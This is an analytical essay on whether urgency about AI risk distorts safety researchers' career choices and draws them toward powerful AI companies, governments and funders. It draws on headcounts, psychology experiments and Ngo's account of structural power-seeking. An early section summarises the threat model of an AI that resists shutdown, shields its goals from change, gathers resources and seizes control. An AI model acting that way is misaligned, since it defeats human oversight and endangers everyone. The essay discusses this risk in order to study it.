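# Urgency about AI risk, career choice and the pull of power

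## The claim and the field it concerns

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field do technical research on AI systems, work on policy, campaign, or run organisations that support this work. Many joined because they believe AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps within a few years. Some then went to work for the companies that build the systems they worry about, or for the governments and funders with the most influence over those companies.

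The innocent reading of this is that a person with those beliefs ought to go where the decisions happen. Some people in the field raise a less comfortable reading about their own community, which is that a sense of emergency leads people into choices that their own reasons don't support, and draws them towards power in particular.

### What the field fears, and where its members work

The central fear is that humans will lose control of AI. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sets out the usual argument. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI systems that can carry out long plans, understand their own situation and outperform people at most mental work. Developers can't yet reliably give such systems the goals they intend. A system with almost any long-term goal also has reason to avoid shutdown, protect the goal from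 change and gather resources, because these would help it achieve that goal. A capable enough system might therefore take control from humanity permanently, and perhaps cause human extinction. 80,000 Hours describes the evidence so far as "far from definitive" but ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

People disagree about where the field of AI safety ends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple view that any research project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, and argue that this view fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations talk. On the simple view, someone who audits hiring software for bias works in AI safety, but many people who worry about extinction would not think of her as a colleague. Any headcount of the field therefore depends on whether it includes people like her.

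The field's members work for four main kinds of employer. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general models, have their own safety teams. Nonprofits such as METR, in Berkeley, test the companies' models for dangerous abilities. University groups such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI do research and train students. Governments also run institutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest.

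These employers are connected through staff, work and funding. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR, which works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of the wealth of major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz depends on AI. Company employees and the OpenAI Foundation also fund the field. So a researcher who turns down a frontier company on principle may still draw a salary that depends on AI share prices.

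*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), traces the field to a few linked ideas, chiefly effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). According to the ethnography, those ideas spread partly through career advice and web forums, as well as forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have left behind some of academia's strengths as well as its flaws. Drawing on the ethnography, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and runs some risk of thinking alike. This history matters for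 the claim about urgency because, if career advice helped create the field, many members may have made the same career move only because they read the same guide.

Newcomers mostly enter the field through courses and fellowships. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, lists the main ones. ARENA is a bootcamp of four to five weeks for engineers. MATS, the largest research programme, gives each participant a mentor for 12 weeks and pays $1,250 a week, and its participants often go on to jobs at AI companies. Astra pays $8,400 a month for five months and requires no earlier experience in AI safety. cleverhack relays estimates that the selective full-time programmes accept 3–10% of applicants, and that Anthropic's own fellowship accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000. Application windows are short, so applicants face deadlines unrelated to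 how soon dangerous AI might arrive.

### How many people this is about

The most widely used figure is a 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same compiler put the total at 400 in 2022, 300 of them technical.

The compiler used an AI research tool to help find organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of staff at each. His list had 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. Readers who knew the organisations soon found problems. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, while the list gave 10. A researcher at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader noticed that the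 new dataset also raised the figures for past years, and estimated from this pattern that the technical count might be too low by 50–100%.

The count is least reliable for company staff, the people the claim is about. The technical list gives Anthropic 40 safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, which is 90 out of 645, or about 14%. But the compiler inferred those numbers largely from each company's research output, and tried to include only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), so an engineer who spends half her week on safety isn't counted. One reader estimated that the DeepMind team alone had more than 40 people. The non-technical list includes governance staff at OpenAI and DeepMind but none at Anthropic. The 14% is therefore closer to a lower bound than an estimate, and can't support the argument that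 the field has kept its distance from the companies.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 count for 2026. 80,000 Hours now thinks "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, more than the 2025 count found, because that count covered only organisations that present themselves as doing AI safety. Figures from training programmes also suggest a larger field. The programmes expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, about twice the number of people counted in the whole field a year earlier, though some of those fellows will go into other work.

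*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) sampled the field differently from the 2025 count and found a different mix of workplaces. Of the 93 AI safety and ethics researchers it surveyed, 66 were academics or students, 18 worked at nonprofits, seven in industry and two in government. Neither study is a census, and the 2025 count mostly left out ethics researchers. A third of the survey's respondents had two years' experience or less.

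Alarm about AI extends well beyond the people counted as safety staff. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing it. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and they outnumber the entire field as counted in 2025. The statement doesn't show whether they were worried before they joined these companies. Some presumably joined because they were worried, and others became worried by watching the technology from inside.

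### The claim as a chain

In full, the claim is a sequence of steps. Take a software engineer who reads about AI risk and finds the argument convincing.

1. She becomes alarmed: she believes a catastrophe could come soon, and she feels it.
2. Her planning narrows. She stops considering options that take years to pay off, and compares fewer of those that remain.
3. She comes to feel personally responsible, because the people working on the problem are few and the rest of the world seems unlikely to act in time.
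4. She looks for leverage, meaning the position from which one person's work would change the outcome most.
5. She finds it with a powerful actor, and attaches herself to a frontier AI company, a government or a large funder, as an employee or as someone who depends on it for money or access.
6. Her judgement changes. She comes to think better of the organisation's plans than she would have from outside.

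The claim and a wider criticism of the field both concern the search for leverage. The criticism is that the field is prone to structural power-seeking, a tendency to take actions that increase one's power whatever the motive.

A chain like this can sound more likely than it is, because each step is plausible once the one before it has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five transitions occurs in 70% of the people who reach it. Then about 17% of those who become alarmed end up with changed judgement. People can also join the chain in the middle. Someone who takes a company job for the salary may come to see the world as her employer does without ever feeling alarmed, so evidence that companies change their employees' minds is not by itself evidence about urgency.

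The weak form of the claim is that urgency affects some people's choices. This is almost certainly true, and a few honest memoirs would establish it. The strong form is that urgency systematically leads people to join the actors they fear. To support it, researchers would want to compare people who hold the same beliefs about AI but feel different amounts of urgency, and find that those who feel more urgency join powerful actors more often. Showing that worried people work at AI companies would not be enough.

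Alarm about AI can also push people away from the companies. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. One resignation can't refute a claim about a general tendency. But the strong form of the claim is true only if urgency moves more people towards the companies than away from them, and a count of arrivals alone would miss people like Coxon.

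### What would count as distortion

Distortion here means a difference between the choice a person makes under felt urgency and the choice her own beliefs and values would support on calm reflection. If she expects transformative AI in three years and a critic expects it in thirty, the critic may think she is wrong, but an error in her forecast would not by itself make her choice distorted. A distorted choice can also turn out well by luck.

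The definition depends on distinguishing a belief from a feeling. The belief that time is short is an estimate, and it gives ordinary reasons for action. Someone who thinks the decisive events will probably be over in four years has less reason to start a six-year doctorate that becomes useful only at the end, and she can work that out calmly. Felt urgency is the feeling that one must act *now*. It often comes with the belief, but it can also come from an application deadline or from friends who are all moving to San Francisco.

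Felt gravity is the sense that the stakes are so serious that ordinary considerations, such as sleep, savings or a promise to a partner, should give way. A person who expects dangerous AI in 2060 can feel this fully without feeling any urgency.

In practice, beliefs and feelings are hard to separate. Someone who is alarmed may find short timelines (estimates that AI of a given power will arrive soon) more convincing than she otherwise would, and she then reasons from an estimate that is partly a product of her alarm. Calm reflection therefore has to re-examine the beliefs as well as the step from beliefs to choice. This makes distortion hard to observe, since nobody can see what the same person would have chosen without the alarm.

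### Why joining a company proves little by itself

A person can decide to join a frontier AI company without her reasoning being distorted. These companies have the most advanced models and make many of the important decisions. She might think a company has a 20% chance of building superintelligent AI safely and that her work could raise this to 20.01%. By her estimate, she would have a one in ten thousand chance of averting a disaster for everyone alive, which she would see as an enormous reason to join. Opponents reply that one more researcher wouldn't improve the odds even that much, and that the company's incentives would wear her down. They may well be right, but this is a disagreement about facts, and people can hold either view without panicking.

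The experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* disagree about whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance capabilities, that is, make AI systems more powerful. One of them thinks effective altruists generally worry too much about speeding AI up. Outsiders still judge people's career choices despite this disagreement. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* began with a joke overheard at a party, in which someone accused a friend at a large safety organisation of selling out. The post argues that people should leave others' career choices alone unless asked for feedback. This is partly a matter of manners, but also of evidence, since the person making the joke seldom knows what other offers the friend had.

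The fact that someone joined a company is, by itself, weak evidence that urgency distorted their judgement. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance of distortion at one in three, and that half of people with distorted judgement would join, compared with 40% of calm people. Learning that the person joined should raise the observer's estimate from 33% to about 38%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, joining is informative only to the extent that calm people in the same position would have done something else.

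At least four explanations besides sound reasoning compete with urgency. The most obvious is pay. If pay explained these career choices, people with no fear of AI would take the same jobs at similar rates. But the companies aren't the only employers that pay well. METR, which has 35 staff, advertises salaries of up to $503,000 and says it lacks people, not money, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview with Barnes.

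A lack of other jobs could also explain a good deal, even though METR has unfilled posts. The field is mainly short of experienced researchers who can work without supervision, while beginners compete for very few places. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications. A junior applicant may accept an offer from a frontier company because it is the only one she gets. If so, she would choose differently once a nonprofit made her an offer, and her feelings about timelines would have little to do with her choice.

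Curiosity also draws people to the companies, because the most capable models are there and some can't be studied anywhere else. Ambition is the hardest motive to tell apart from urgency about AI risk. Someone who wants to matter and someone who feels responsible for the future will look for the same positions and give the same reasons in their applications, and they may not know themselves which motive is driving them.

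## How urgency changes a career plan

In the second step of the chain, the alarmed engineer considers fewer options. A calm person with her beliefs would also drop some of the slower ones. Only dropping more than that could count as distortion, so it helps to know roughly how many a calm person would drop.

### What short timelines can justify

A toy model with illustrative numbers gives a rough answer. If the engineer starts work today, she produces value *v* a year. If she trains first, she produces nothing for *k* years and then *m* times *v* a year. Each year, with probability *h*, the opportunity to do useful work ends for good, perhaps because the decisive events are over or because AI systems do the kind of work she trained for.

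If she starts now, she gets one year of work for certain, a second with probability 1 − *h*, a third with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on. These add up to an expected total of *v*/*h*. Training multiplies each later year by *m*, but she gets those years only if the window outlasts the training, which has probability (1 − *h*)^*k*. Her expected total is then *m*(1 − *h*)^*k* times *v*/*h*, so training wins when

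*m*(1 − *h*)^*k* > 1.

Training comes out ahead only if the chance that the window is still open when she finishes is greater than 1/*m*. If three years of training would double her output, that chance must be above 1/2, which means *h* must be below about 21% a year. At 10% a year, training comes out ahead by 46%, but at 30% it falls behind by 31%. So a person who revises her estimate of *h* from 10% to 30% has a good reason to abandon a three-year course.

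Short timelines don't always rule out training. A one-year course that raises her output by 30% breaks even at about 23% a year, and a six-year doctorate that triples it breaks even at about 17%. These thresholds are closer together than the difference in length might suggest. They depend heavily on *m*, the multiplier on her output, which is mostly guesswork, and someone in a hurry to start could easily guess too low.

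The shape of the forecast also matters. Suppose *h* is 20%, so the engineer can expect five useful years on average. Training is then ahead by about 2%, which is effectively a tie. Now suppose she knows the window will close in exactly five years. Starting now gives her five years at *v*, while training leaves two years at 2*v*, so training falls behind by 20%. The average is the same in both cases, but the first includes some chance of a much longer window, in which training comes out well ahead. One way felt urgency could distort a plan is by leading someone who believes the spread-out forecast to treat it as a fixed date, which is a mistake even if her timelines are sensible.

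The model leaves out a good deal, including any useful work she might do while training. Skilled work might be worth most just before the window closes, which favours training, or early work might shape what everyone else does later, which favours starting now.

It also assumes that *v* is positive. *A simple argument for trying less hard*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists reasons to doubt this for much AI safety work. Regulation could raise the risk of conflict between great powers. Unhelpful research could create a false sense of security, and useful research could speed up AI. The post doesn't endorse every item on its list, but it quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, on the odds that his own work does more good than harm: "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49."

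Suppose the engineer's work does an amount of good *v* with probability *p* and otherwise does equal harm. Its expected value is then (2*p* − 1)*v*, which is only 2% of *v* when *p* is 51%. Urgency may make a year's work matter ten times as much, but that multiplies the possible harm by ten too. She learns nothing about *p* from the urgency, and if *p* is below one half, starting sooner makes the expected outcome worse.

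This kind of uncertainty makes learning much more valuable. If three years of study raised *p* from 51% to 55%, the expected value of her work would go up fivefold, and the study would be worth it unless *h* exceeded about 42% a year. But if she began at 90%, the same four points would add only a tenth, and she'd do better to start work immediately at almost any *h* people take seriously. Two people with identical timelines can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to study first, depending on how sure they are that the work helps. Three years of study might also leave her no better at telling help from harm.

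### What hurry does in experiments

People's feelings about time can differ from a benchmark like this even when the arithmetic is trivial. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments in which people chose between an urgent task and a more rewarding one. Press Herald describes one with 124 participants, in which both tasks involved writing product reviews and differed only in that one earned three chocolates and the other five. Most people chose the five. *Mere Urgency Effect*, from the marketing newsletter Why We Buy, reports that 13.3% chose the three.

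Another group learned that one task would expire in ten minutes and the other in 24 hours. A program supposedly assigned the rewards at random, but it always gave the urgent task the smaller reward. In this group, 31% chose the urgent task.

Doing urgent tasks first can be sensible, because they may be easier, their rewards may be more certain, and the important task may still be there afterwards. Zhu and colleagues designed the experiments to control for these reasons, and the deadline still affected people's choices. Some participants chose an option that was plainly worse by their own standards, which comes close to the definition of distortion used here. But more than two-thirds still took the better reward, and by the newsletter's figure the deadline changed the choices of about 18 people in 100.

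The effect was stronger among people who said they felt busy. Zhu thinks busy people become chronically sensitive to time pressure, although chasing deadlines may instead make people busy. Medical Xpress (2018) reports a companion finding that could matter more for someone considering a long course: a distant deadline can make a task seem harder, which makes people more likely to put it off or quit. If so, a six-year degree might look more daunting than it is because the end is far away. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the mere urgency effect, so it is hard to know how far to trust the 31% figure.

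An older and more famous experiment studied people hurrying to do something good. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) recruited students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each prepared a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates, and then walked to the next building to record it. An assistant told some students that they were late, others that the room was ready, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, every student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those told the room was ready and 10% of those told they were late.

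These percentages come from only 40 usable participants and represent five of eight, ten of 22 and one of ten. If two more of the late students had stopped, the last figure would have been 30%. The effect of hurry was still statistically significant by the usual test. The evidence is much weaker for the claim, often repeated alongside it, that thinking about the Good Samaritan made no difference. *Good Samaritans in experiments*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, points out that ten of the 19 students preparing the parable offered help, compared with six of the 21 preparing the other talk. The experiment was too small to confirm this large difference, but Darley and Batson described it as a lack of effect.

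When Darley and Batson interviewed the hurried students afterwards, almost all remembered the man and agreed, on reflection, that he might have needed help. Some hadn't realized at the time that they were making a choice. Others had, and arrived visibly anxious. They had to choose between helping him and hurrying to someone who was depending on them, which is why Darley and Batson attribute the result to "conflict, rather than callousness". The engineer could likewise leave her degree without registering that finishing it was an option, and that would clearly be a distortion. If she instead weighed the degree against colleagues who need her now and chose the colleagues, it would be less clear that urgency had distorted her decision.

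Later work gives little support for a general rule that people under time pressure behave worse. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion*, a 2025 paper on children's helping, describes the adult studies as contradictory, with some finding that pressure makes people more cooperative and others that it makes them more selfish. Early positive results have also tended to shrink when repeated. One well-known experiment found that people gave more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly. The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 preregistered replications of it, and the difference almost disappeared when the analysis included everyone eligible. *Does Honesty Require Time?* reports that time pressure didn't increase cheating in a replication with 428 people, though it had in two original studies with 72 people each. None of these studies repeated the walk to the next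 building, so they didn't test the hurry result.

Scarcity theory is a more general explanation of why planning might narrow. In 2012 Anuj Shah and two colleagues proposed that a shortage of anything, including time, draws people's attention to managing that shortage and away from everything else, an effect psychologists call tunnelling. If the theory is right, merely believing that they have few years left would make people more likely to overlook the later years.

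The main evidence came from computer games. In one, players fired blueberries at targets. "Rich" players had 150 shots, or 15 per level, while "poor" players had 30, or three per level. The poor players took longer to aim and scored more points per shot. Some players could also borrow shots from later levels, giving up two for each one they used. The poor players borrowed 24% of their budget, compared with 2% for the rich, and finished worse off than poor players who couldn't borrow. Other experiments used a timed quiz, and players who were short of time over-borrowed too.

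After an outside team failed to reproduce the paper's first experiment, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir reran all five with much larger samples, roughly 900 to 1,400 people in each after exclusions. *An exercise in self-replication* reports that nine of the 13 original results held up, two were much weaker and two failed. The over-borrowing was robust. One of the two failures was the 2012 correlation between how long poor players spent aiming and how much they went on to borrow, which had been the most direct sign that concentrating on the present came at the expense of the future.

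tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, accept the behaviour and reject the explanation. On the first three shots of a level, which everyone could take, the poor players in the larger replication did no better than the rich. The rich had lower averages because they kept firing when few targets were left. The poor players also had far more opportunities to borrow, because they ran out of shots and could borrow on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for the rich. When players did have the option, the poor took it 69% of the time and the rich took it every time.

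Only 40% of the rich players ever reached that point, compared with 90% of the poor, and those who did may have been unusual. Tho Pesch and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment that offered everyone the same ten chances to give up shots now for insurance against later losses. Eight of the policies were worth buying and two were scams. Poor players bought as many of the good policies as rich players did, and fewer of the scams.

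The wider research on scarcity has also held up poorly. In *Replicating scarcity*, Collins discusses an audit in which only four of 20 studies gave a significant result when repeated, although he thinks parts of the idea will survive.

If tho Pesch and colleagues are right, people who are short of time more often have to choose between spending now and saving for later, and they lose out when the terms are bad. The shortage needn't narrow their thinking. The engineer with short timelines would then be much like the poor player. Her choices might seem reckless to someone with thirty years to work with, even if she reasons just as well as he does.

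The distinction between having little time and feeling urgent also has some direct experimental support. In *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, a study from January 2025, people planned routes on maps. The researchers separately varied how long participants had, whether they had to wait, and whether they received messages that gave them a sense of urgency. Only the urgent messages made people feel more pressed and stressed. The messages also affected how well people planned, but the messages and the stress were associated with performance in opposite directions. The researchers hadn't expected this and called for replications.

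### From minutes to months

None of these participants was choosing a career, which is a very different decision. The engineer has weeks or months to decide, can ask people who disagree with her, and can change her mind after a year. She also stands to lose far more than two chocolates, which should make her more careful. But the pressure in a laboratory ends with the session, while hers may go on for years, among friends who all feel it too. The finding about busy people suggests that living with the pressure wouldn't make her immune to it.

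*Deadlines make you productive, but what do they do to your motivation?*, a 2023 study of university students, comes closer to the right time-scale. As exams approached, the students studied more while their motivation to study declined. One explanation discussed in the study is that other activities became less attractive because the students felt guilty about doing them. That sounds a lot like some accounts of working in AI safety. But the exam date was real and the students were right to respond to it, so the result can't show that a deadline led anyone to choose badly.

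The laboratory findings probably apply best to the small decisions that make up a career. A fellowship closes on Friday, or an offer expires in a week, but the engineer has no deadline for deciding what to do with the next ten years, just as Zhu has none for the doctor's check-up she admits to putting off. If the mere urgency effect is real, we should expect the engineer to fill in the application and leave the larger question for later, several times over. She would then more or less settle that question through a series of applications, without ever making a large decision in a panic.

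A training programme could test this by randomly giving applicants either one week or two months to decide, then asking them a year later whether they would make the same choice again. Until someone does, the experiments support the fairly modest claim that a short window can make a poor option more attractive to a minority of people. They don't show that a belief about the 2030s does the same thing over months of deliberation.

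### How much of a life to suspend

A career plan also includes how hard to work and what to give up for that work. Anna Salamon, who knows many people in the field, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. She wrote about this question in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) after various people told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of AI.

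She argues that how much to sacrifice depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may be right to skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping normally. Similarly, people can skip exercise, spend their savings and rely on favours from friends for a while before it starts to hurt them.

How urgency should change a career plan also depends on how well one knows the remedy. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what she needs, so it may make sense for her to work long hours at a job that leaves her too tired to think. Without such knowledge, it is better to build general abilities, since they are useful whatever the remedy turns out to be. Salamon thinks AI risk is an emergency whose remedy is poorly understood. In 2022 she said she wouldn't be too surprised if the most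 dangerous period came within a couple of years, or more than thirty years later, and she based her argument more on this poor understanding than on any view about timing.

The point about maps adds something that the break-even calculation misses. Suppose, again for illustration, that a narrow specialism would be worth three times as much as general skill if the engineer has picked the right problem, and nothing if she hasn't. Then she should specialise only if she is more than one-third confident in her pick. Shorter timelines don't raise that confidence by themselves, but they may do so indirectly, because it is easier to see what needs doing when the dangerous systems are nearly built. By then the engineer might know which model to test and whom to tell. Salamon would presumably allow for this, since she accepts that people with better plans have a better case for overworking, though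 she has doubts even about them.

Salamon distinguishes two ways that alarm can change someone's life. One is a wake-up call, like those some people report after nearly dying. People drop stale habits and obligations, and may find courage, look after their friendships, or try research that could surprise them. The other is borrowing from the future, where people get more done this month by using up what they will need next year. The two can feel similar to the person experiencing them, so Salamon suggests looking at what happens to the person's long-term abilities. People who have woken up tend to exercise, read widely and keep their homes the way they like them, while people who are borrowing live on stimulants, say they have no time for textbooks, and struggle to take an interest in anything new.

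Salamon saw more borrowing than she thought useful. She describes people in effective altruism burning themselves out on "random ML internships", meaning junior machine learning jobs with no clear connection to the risk that was supposed to justify the effort. A number of people had told her that effective altruism or AI safety cost them the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests. If that is common, then besides limiting the jobs people consider, urgency weakens the general skills they would need if their first plan failed and the curiosity that might have shown them it was failing. But Salamon was reporting what she had heard from many, though not all, of the people around her, and she gives no rates. People also burn out as junior doctors and game developers, and she remarks that much of the wider world seems to treat too many things as emergencies.

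One reader of the post explained the appeal differently, having noticed that they were "drawn to scenarios where all the moves are forced moves". In a fire there is no awkwardness and little to weigh up, because people just do whatever puts it out. On this account, some people may find an emergency restful because it relieves them of deciding what to do with their lives. The feeling has something in common with what psychologists call compensatory control, in which people who feel they are losing control look for order elsewhere. This is one person's introspection, but unlike the arithmetic, it predicts that someone attracted to forced moves would resist evidence that she has more time, even though the news ought to please her.

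Time may be short, and Salamon's own first principle grants that some sacrifice is then correct. The difficulty is in saying how short. Suppose the engineer can produce 30% more this year by overworking, but will then produce 30% less in every later year. She comes out ahead only if *h*, the yearly chance that the window closes, is above 50%. The threshold for skipping three years of training was about 21%, so on these numbers she should give up the doctorate but not overwork if *h* is anywhere between about 21% and 50%.

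The result depends heavily on how long the damage lasts. If a year of overwork is followed by only one weaker year, the sprint is worthwhile at any *h* above zero, because the gain is certain and she may never have to live through the loss. If it is followed by two weaker years, *h* has to be above about 38%. So people who defend sprinting and people who warn against it may agree about timelines but disagree about whether burnout heals. Salamon's worry about people who lose the capacity for serious interests is that they sometimes don't recover. Someone who has watched friends recover over a summer will reach a different conclusion.

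*A simple argument for trying less hard* makes a case against overwork that would apply even to a person who never burned out. Since it is unclear whether the work helps or harms, people need to stay alert to signs that they are doing harm. Intense effort makes this harder, because it tempts them to interpret the evidence in favour of whatever they are already doing and leaves them less room to reflect. All else being equal, they should therefore try less hard. The argument is stronger for people trying to influence the long-term future than for those working on, say, malaria, who can be fairly confident that bed nets help. Yet the first group tends to be more intense.

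The argument depends entirely on the claim that effort distorts judgement, and the post offers little evidence for it. A footnote says the point is well known in psychology, and adds that Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the sentence. The claim is plausible, since people tend to defend projects they have worked hard on. But effort also exposes people to the facts. An engineer who spends sixty hours a week testing a safety method may find out sooner than a colleague who spends twenty that it doesn't work. The post doesn't estimate how much less hard people should try, and allows that arguments for trying harder might outweigh its own. Another footnote concedes that people who worry about the long term often face more urgency, and so may reasonably sacrifice more of their well-being.

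A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that checking one's own reasoning can be hard work too, so the advice should be to go less hard in "a particular pre-determined direction". The amended advice is compatible with very short timelines. An engineer who expects four more useful years can work long hours throughout, as long as she spends some of those hours asking whether she is still working on the right thing.

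## How feeling responsible for the outcome leads to seeking power

Someone who keeps reasonable hours and an open mind can still come to feel that the outcome depends on her. In the third and fourth steps of the chain, the engineer takes on that responsibility and looks for leverage. Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) gives the best-known account of where this leads. Ngo wrote it as a governance researcher at OpenAI, having previously worked at DeepMind.

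### A field that gathers power

Ngo calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". The term covers any tendency to act in ways that significantly increase one's power, whatever the motive, so it can apply to a modest and generous person. He gives six examples. People in the field try to raise a lot of money, gain influence in governments and companies, and control how AI systems get their values. They favour people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. They try to keep some research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from being released, and they recruit students, some still in high school.

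Ngo accepts that nobody gets anything done without seeking some power, but he claims that the AI safety community seeks it more than most other advocacy groups do. He suggests three causes. First, the community is unusually consequentialist. Its members judge actions by their results, and anyone who reasons backwards from a desired result will soon notice that power would help. Second, its members feel more urgency and responsibility than most activists. Many believe that the rest of the world won't act until it is too late, and that someone therefore needs a central plan. Third, the community focuses on elites with similar motives, partly because it is young and its subject is abstract, and partly because of who happened to start it. In the comments, he added rapid growth as a fourth cause.

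Only the second cause involves alarm, and Ngo doesn't estimate how much each contributes. A calm consequentialist who expected to have decades would also see that money and influence are useful. Isolating the effect of feeling responsible would require comparing people who have the same moral outlook and the same contacts but differ in how much they think the outcome depends on them. Ngo's own observations of the field are some evidence, but he doesn't make that comparison.

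Power helps with almost any goal. People who work on AI risk already make this argument about AI systems, and it applies just as well to the people making it. Someone who wants to prevent extinction and someone who wants to be important will both try to join the government's advisory board, and both will say they want to prevent extinction.

Suppose the official who has to choose thinks 80% of applicants are sincere, and that the insincere ones apply just as often and give the same reasons. An application is then no evidence of sincerity either way, so her estimate stays at 80%. If an insincere member would do more than four times as much harm as a sincere one would do good, she should turn down a person she believes is probably honest. This is roughly why Ngo thinks it is sensible for outsiders to look at how a proposal would change the balance of power, even when the arguments for it are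 good.

### Resistance and the wish for control

Ngo expects attempts to gain power to meet resistance whatever the motive, and he lists five kinds the AI safety field has already faced. Critics opposed decisions not to release AI models publicly, and objected to billionaires' control of the field's funding. Some journalists treated AI safety as something close to a conspiracy. Researchers in AI ethics asked whose values the machines would follow. A movement to speed up AI formed around open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

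He doesn't advise the field to do whatever it takes to avoid criticism. It is easy to overestimate the harm of bad publicity, and preventing it is often worse than putting up with it. But damage to a reputation accumulates, and once people have taken sides they find it harder to work out what is true.

Readers disputed the last of the five examples most. Ngo argued that the accelerationists were just scattered anonymous Twitter accounts until AI safety advocates attacked open-source AI and gave them an enemy. He mentioned flags that adapted the libertarian slogan "come and take it" to computer chips, and libertarians he knew who had moved towards the accelerationists because both groups opposed SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law. Another reader thought that people who want the fastest possible progress would always have fought people who want to slow it down. I think the conflict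 was probably inevitable, but Ngo could still be right about when and how well the accelerationists organised.

In a later edit, Ngo warned against believing that it is your job to "ensure" a good outcome, or to find a plan "sufficient" for one, because other people might be unreasonable enough to ruin the plan. He thought this might be the post's most important practical lesson.

Some invented numbers show how strong this pressure could be. Suppose twenty companies, ministries and funders each have an independent 5% chance of wrecking a plan. The plan then has about a 36% chance of surviving. Someone who only wants to contribute might persuade one company to be more careful, cutting its chance of wrecking the plan to 1%, and be content with raising the plan's odds to 37%. Someone who has to ensure success can't stop there. Even to reach 90%, she would have to cut the chance of wrecking the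 plan to about 0.5% for each of the twenty. Persuading them one at a time would take years, so she may start to think about how to overrule them.

People tend to resist when they notice that someone is trying to control them. The plan then backfires, so the person seeking control becomes more worried and tries to gain more of it, which provokes more resistance. Ngo describes this as a self-reinforcing loop. How bad it gets depends on how much additional worry each unit of worry eventually produces. If each unit produces half a unit more, total worry settles at twice its starting level. At nine-tenths of a unit it settles at ten times, and at one unit or above it grows without limit. Ngo gives no evidence about which case is typical. Some people presumably leave the loop early because they fail at lobbying once and decide they are no good at it.

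He says nobody should think this way "unless you're literally the US President (and maybe not even then)". He thinks everyone else should make contributions that will help if the wider world cooperates. He is optimistic that it will, because he expects more people to start worrying as AI improves. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later are some evidence for that prediction. But his advice depends on this happening in time, which people with short timelines doubt.

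### Ngo's remedies

Ngo also expects the contest to get harder. People who took AI seriously early could invest money, time and contacts to gain much more power later. As everyone else notices how valuable control over AI is, people who are extremely good at power struggles will join in, and a movement of researchers may not do well against them.

Ngo suggests two remedies. The field should pay more attention to legitimacy, for example by informing the public or designing safeguards that stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. It should also value broad competence. An official's ability to respond sensibly to a confusing and stressful situation matters more than whether she already worries about AI, since she will probably come to worry about it anyway. Ngo later explained in the comments that both remedies mean accepting less power. A movement that puts competence first won't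 try as hard to get its own candidate appointed, and one that cares about legitimacy will sometimes fail to get its ideas adopted.

There is a little evidence that openness can work. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that ControlAI, the advocacy group he works with, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. The group cold-emailed politicians and told them plainly what it feared, although some people had advised it to stick to current issues. Politicians can easily give this kind of support, and it doesn't change the law. Briefing lawmakers is also an attempt to gain influence in government, so the campaign would still count as structurally power-seeking. But it might provoke less suspicion, because anyone can see what it is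 for.

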